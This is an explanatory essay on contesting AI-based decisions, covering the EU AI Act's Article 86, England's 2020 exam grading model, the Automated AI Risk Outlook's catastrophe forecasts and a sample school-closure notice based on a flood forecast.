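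An explanation of how different data would have changed the result helps people find errors. A customer who learns that she would have passed without an unpaid bill from 2021 knows to check whether the bill was hers. Such an explanation is much less useful for judging whether the probability is calibrated, because that requires the results of many other customers.

BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should help people recognise a possible breach of the law and complain about it. BEUC also wants companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, which would help people who don't know that an AI was involved.

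### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on AI output, including some in which an official or employee has the final say. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 doesn't apply where EU law already provides the same right.

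Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it will have no practical effect until 2 December 2027. Under the Act's timetable as amended in July 2026, given in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules that define which systems are high-risk will not apply to the systems Article 86 covers until that date, and no system legally counts as high-risk before then. The European Commission acknowledged this in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), while the delay was still a proposal. Late technical standards and a need for more guidance contributed to the delay, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

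### Decisions that affect everyone

None of these rights would help much with the school closure. The GDPR gives parents no right to an explanation of a flood forecast, because the forecast isn't about any particular parent and normally uses no personal data. Article 86 covers only certain uses of AI, such as in employment, education and law enforcement, so it could apply to a system that grades pupils but probably not to an ordinary flood model. It also excludes AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure such as road traffic and water supply, even though a fault there could affect a whole town.

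Anyone who suspects a breach of the AI Act's high-risk rules can complain to a national authority, so a residents' group could complain without showing that a decision singled out any of its members. But the complaint has to be about a breach of the Act, and a lawful system can still lead to a bad closure decision. Several countries also had not yet appointed some of the authorities when the Future of Privacy Forum reviewed the timetable.

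Parents can still turn to ordinary politics and administrative law. In England, for example, they can request documents under freedom of information law, complain to their councillors, vote them out or ask a judge to review the decision. A judge would mainly consider whether the council had acted lawfully and rationally, not whether keeping the schools open would have been better. These routes are also slow. A public body normally has 20 working days to answer a request for information, and Thursday's closure will be over by then. Most parents can realistically aim only to change the rule the council applies next time.

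Many people would want a say in that rule. In a survey of more than 2,000 British adults for the innovation charity Nesta, 52% wanted public bodies to consult people before introducing AI in public services, while one in five would leave the decision to experts (Horton, 2025, *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns*). A council could consult residents on its threshold before the flood season, when nobody yet knows which days the threshold will affect.

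### England's exam grades in 2020

Consultation does not guarantee that people will accept the result. In 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of COVID-19, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, consulted the public on how to award grades without them. It then used a statistical model to predict the grade each pupil would have received.

Schools estimated their pupils' grades and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, the model used the ranking but not the estimates. It started from the grades the school's pupils had achieved in recent years, adjusted them for the current pupils' earlier results, and assigned them in rank order. On 13 August, about 39% of A-level grades, which decide most university places, were lower than the schools' estimates.

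The reference class caused much of the anger. An outstanding pupil at a school where nobody had recently got the top grade was unlikely to get it. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which were usually higher, and such classes were more common at private schools.

Pupils also couldn't see how uncertain the predictions were, because each received only a letter grade. In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, the model matched the real A-level grade only about 60% of the time, though it was usually within one grade. These figures overstated the model's accuracy, because Ofqual ranked pupils in the tests by their actual exam marks, which teachers in 2020 did not have. Suppose a pupil who received a B had a 60% chance of a B in the exam, a 20% chance of an A and a 20% chance of a C. If a university place required an A, the pupil couldn't tell from the letter that they had a one-in-five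 chance of earning the place.

The appeals process covered few of the likely objections. Pupils could not appeal for themselves, and schools could not tell them their estimated grades or ranks before results day. Schools could appeal if the model had used the wrong data or their past results were unrepresentative, but not because a teacher had misjudged a pupil's rank. Ofqual published a technical report of more than 300 pages on results day, but, like the algorithm in the Austrian case, it was of little use to someone who wanted to understand their own result.

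Protests and threats of legal action led the government, on 17 August, to let pupils have the higher of the teacher's estimate and the model's grade. The share of A-level grades at A or above rose to nearly 40%, from about a quarter the year before. Ofqual had wanted to keep grades comparable from year to year. Pupils could reasonably dispute that value judgment, but not through an appeal. No one can check how accurate the predictions were, because the exams never took place.

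### The Automated AI Risk Outlook

Some forecasts for the public can't be scored for decades. In September 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute began publishing AI models' forecasts of global catastrophes, meaning events that kill at least 10% of the world's population. The project, the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), reports the median of four leading language models' probabilities (Forecasting Research Institute, *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts*, 2026). The institute had put similar questions to a panel of experts a few months earlier.

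| Forecast | AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| Any catastrophe by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any catastrophe by 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes weekly forecasts in which each AI model does its own web research and submits its probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. This helps outsiders make specific objections, because they can check whether a source exists and supports the rationale. But a rationale that cites good sources may still not explain why the probability is 6% and not 2%.

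Readers can also subtract the first row of the table from the second to estimate the risk of catastrophes by 2050 that AI does not cause. The result is about 2.5% for the models and 2.2% for the experts, though medians don't subtract exactly. The two groups nearly agree about these other dangers, so anyone who wants to dispute the models' higher total should focus on the risk from AI.

A critic can compare forecasts for different dates in the same way. The models forecast a 0.01% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months and a 0.47% chance by the end of 2030. This implies that the yearly risk will soon be about 14 times its current level. The implied risk then rises to about 0.28 percentage points a year between 2031 and 2050, and falls to about 0.13 after that. There may be good reasons for this pattern, and a critic can look for them in the rationales.

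The median also hides a disagreement. For 2050, Anthropic's Opus 5 gave the lowest of the four forecasts, 1.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra gave the highest, 7.5%. The median of 6% is the average of the middle two forecasts, and neither can exceed 7.5%, so both must be at least 4.5%. Opus 5's forecast is therefore at most a third of any other model's. All four models come from Anthropic or OpenAI, so the agreement among the other three is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

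Some of the definitions contain value judgments. For example, one threshold in the outlook's forecasts of smaller harms from AI is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. This equates one death with $2.2 million in damage. Readers could dispute that figure without disputing any of the probabilities.

A few of AIRO's forecasts can be scored soon. On 10 September, the models predicted that the best AI system in March 2027 would score 176 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of general ability. Anyone can check that prediction then. But an accurate forecast of AI progress would be only weak evidence that the models' forecasts of catastrophe are accurate.

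The long-range forecasts can hardly be scored. If no AI-caused catastrophe has happened by the end of 2050, the result will favour the experts' 2% over the models' 6% by a factor of only 1.04 (0.98/0.94). The short-range forecasts don't help much either, since almost everyone expects a year without a catastrophe.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* objects more broadly that human extinction caused by AI has no useful reference class, because past events are too different. It argues that no theory is good enough to supply a probability without them, so the estimates lack the justification that policymaking needs. The Forecasting Research Institute answers that the parity result on ForecastBench gives "some basis" for trusting such estimates, but that benchmark's questions have answers within months or a few years. Alexander thinks researchers still have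 to find out how quickly this accuracy declines on less traditional questions.

Because of this objection, a government should not justify a law by citing "6%" alone. The objection is a weaker argument against publishing the number. Officials who consider the risk will have a rough probability in mind anyway, and a published one comes with reasons that other people can examine.

### Designing systems that people can challenge

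Researchers call a system contestable if people can effectively challenge it throughout its development and use. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022), a literature review, identifies five features that make this possible: safeguards against harmful behaviour, ways for people to control automated decisions, explanations, human review on request, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. AIRO has explanations and some material for outside scrutiny. The exam model had a technical report but very little human review.

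Experiments on whether such features work have given mixed results. *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested different ways to appeal against a decision by a social media platform's automated moderation. People given any of these appeals felt the decision was no fairer, and felt no more in control, than people given no appeal. In their written appeals, many people disputed the particular decision, but others disputed the platform's aims or its use of automation, which an ordinary appeal can't change.

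Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) reached a more hopeful result in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, for which they asked 267 people to judge an automated loan decision. Explanations made people feel better informed, and the chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. Human oversight had no detectable effect.

Both experiments measured how people felt about the process, not whether they found real errors or got wrong decisions reversed. A company could therefore improve its results in such experiments with an appeals process that almost never changes a decision. A better experiment would include decisions with known errors and count how many people found the errors. The nearest evidence comes from the law school admission questions, where people who saw an AI's explanation corrected more of its mistakes than people who saw only its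 probabilities.

### Partisan dismissal and "the model says so"

Some officials worry that openness will give opponents more to attack. With AIRO, campaigners against and for regulation can quote the 1.5% and the 7.5% respectively without mentioning the other number. People also judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. In *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same two studies, one on each side. Each group found the study supporting its own view more convincing, and both groups found material for criticism in the studies' details. Horton reports that 41% of people in the Nesta survey thought AI was dangerous and should not be used in the public sector. Many of them might reject an AI forecast regardless of its record.

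The opposite worry is that an official will answer every objection by citing the model. SCHUFA and its customers came close to this, since the company left the decision to lenders, who nearly always followed the score. A parent who objects about lost wages may get an answer about river levels, as if the forecast had settled both questions. Few parents can examine a model, so this answer is hard to challenge, and it lets the official avoid defending the threshold.

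Keeping the reasons for a forecast secret won't stop partisan opponents from dismissing it, and it leaves the council with nothing to persuade everyone else. The council can limit the harm from such dismissals by asking objectors what exactly they dispute. "The AI is biased" then becomes a claim about the data, the record, the comparison or the threshold, which someone can investigate. The council must also answer the specific point each objector raises. Parents with time and education will find it easier to write such objections, so the council should also accept them by telephone and help people work out what they are objecting to.

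### A notice for the school closure

The following notice uses the flood example and a wording similar to the one discussed earlier for the forecast.

| Part of the notice | Text |
|---|---|
| Decision | "All schools will close on Thursday. The council's head of emergency planning made this decision at 4 p.m. on Wednesday." |
| Forecast | "There is a 20% chance that the river will come over the wall at Mill Street on Thursday, and an 80% chance that it will not." |
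| Data | "An AI flood model made this forecast at 2 p.m. It relied mainly on the upstream gauge, which read 2.4 metres." |
| Record | "The model has given this forecast on 150 days since 2010. The river came over the wall on 31 of them." |
| Threshold | "We close schools when the chance is above 12.5%. We judge that, in a flood, closing prevents eight times as much harm as a lost school day causes. We assume that pupils are safer at home." |
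| Who loses | "Closing costs most for parents who are paid by the hour. They can apply to the council for help." |
| What would change the decision | "If the gauge falls below 2.1 metres by 8 p.m., the chance will be below 12.5% and schools will open." |
| How to object | "To report an error in the data, call us before 8 p.m. To object to the record, the comparison or the threshold, write or call by the end of the month. Three councillors will reply within 21 days and can change the rule." |

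A parent who sees that the gauge is jammed can call that evening, when the council may still have time to open the schools. Another parent may notice that the record starts in 2010 and ask how many of the floods came after the dredging. The answer, 3 floods in 40 days, might persuade the councillors to leave out the older days. A parent whose street is on a hill can challenge the assumption that pupils are equally safe at home, or ask why one rule covers every school. If a parent objects only that AI can't predict the weather, the council will reply by citing the record.

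To provide this notice, the council has to keep records, inspect its gauge and pay for the help it offers. If it publishes the 12.5% figure, people may accuse it of putting a price on children's safety, although any rule for closing schools does that implicitly. The right to object also means little if the councillors never change the rule, so they should publish how many objections they received and what they changed.

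The notice is too long for a phone alert, so the council could send the decision, the forecast and the deadline for reporting errors, with a link to the rest. In a sudden storm, it may not have time even for that. It should publish the threshold and the reasons for it in September, so that on the day it only has to add the forecast and the data.
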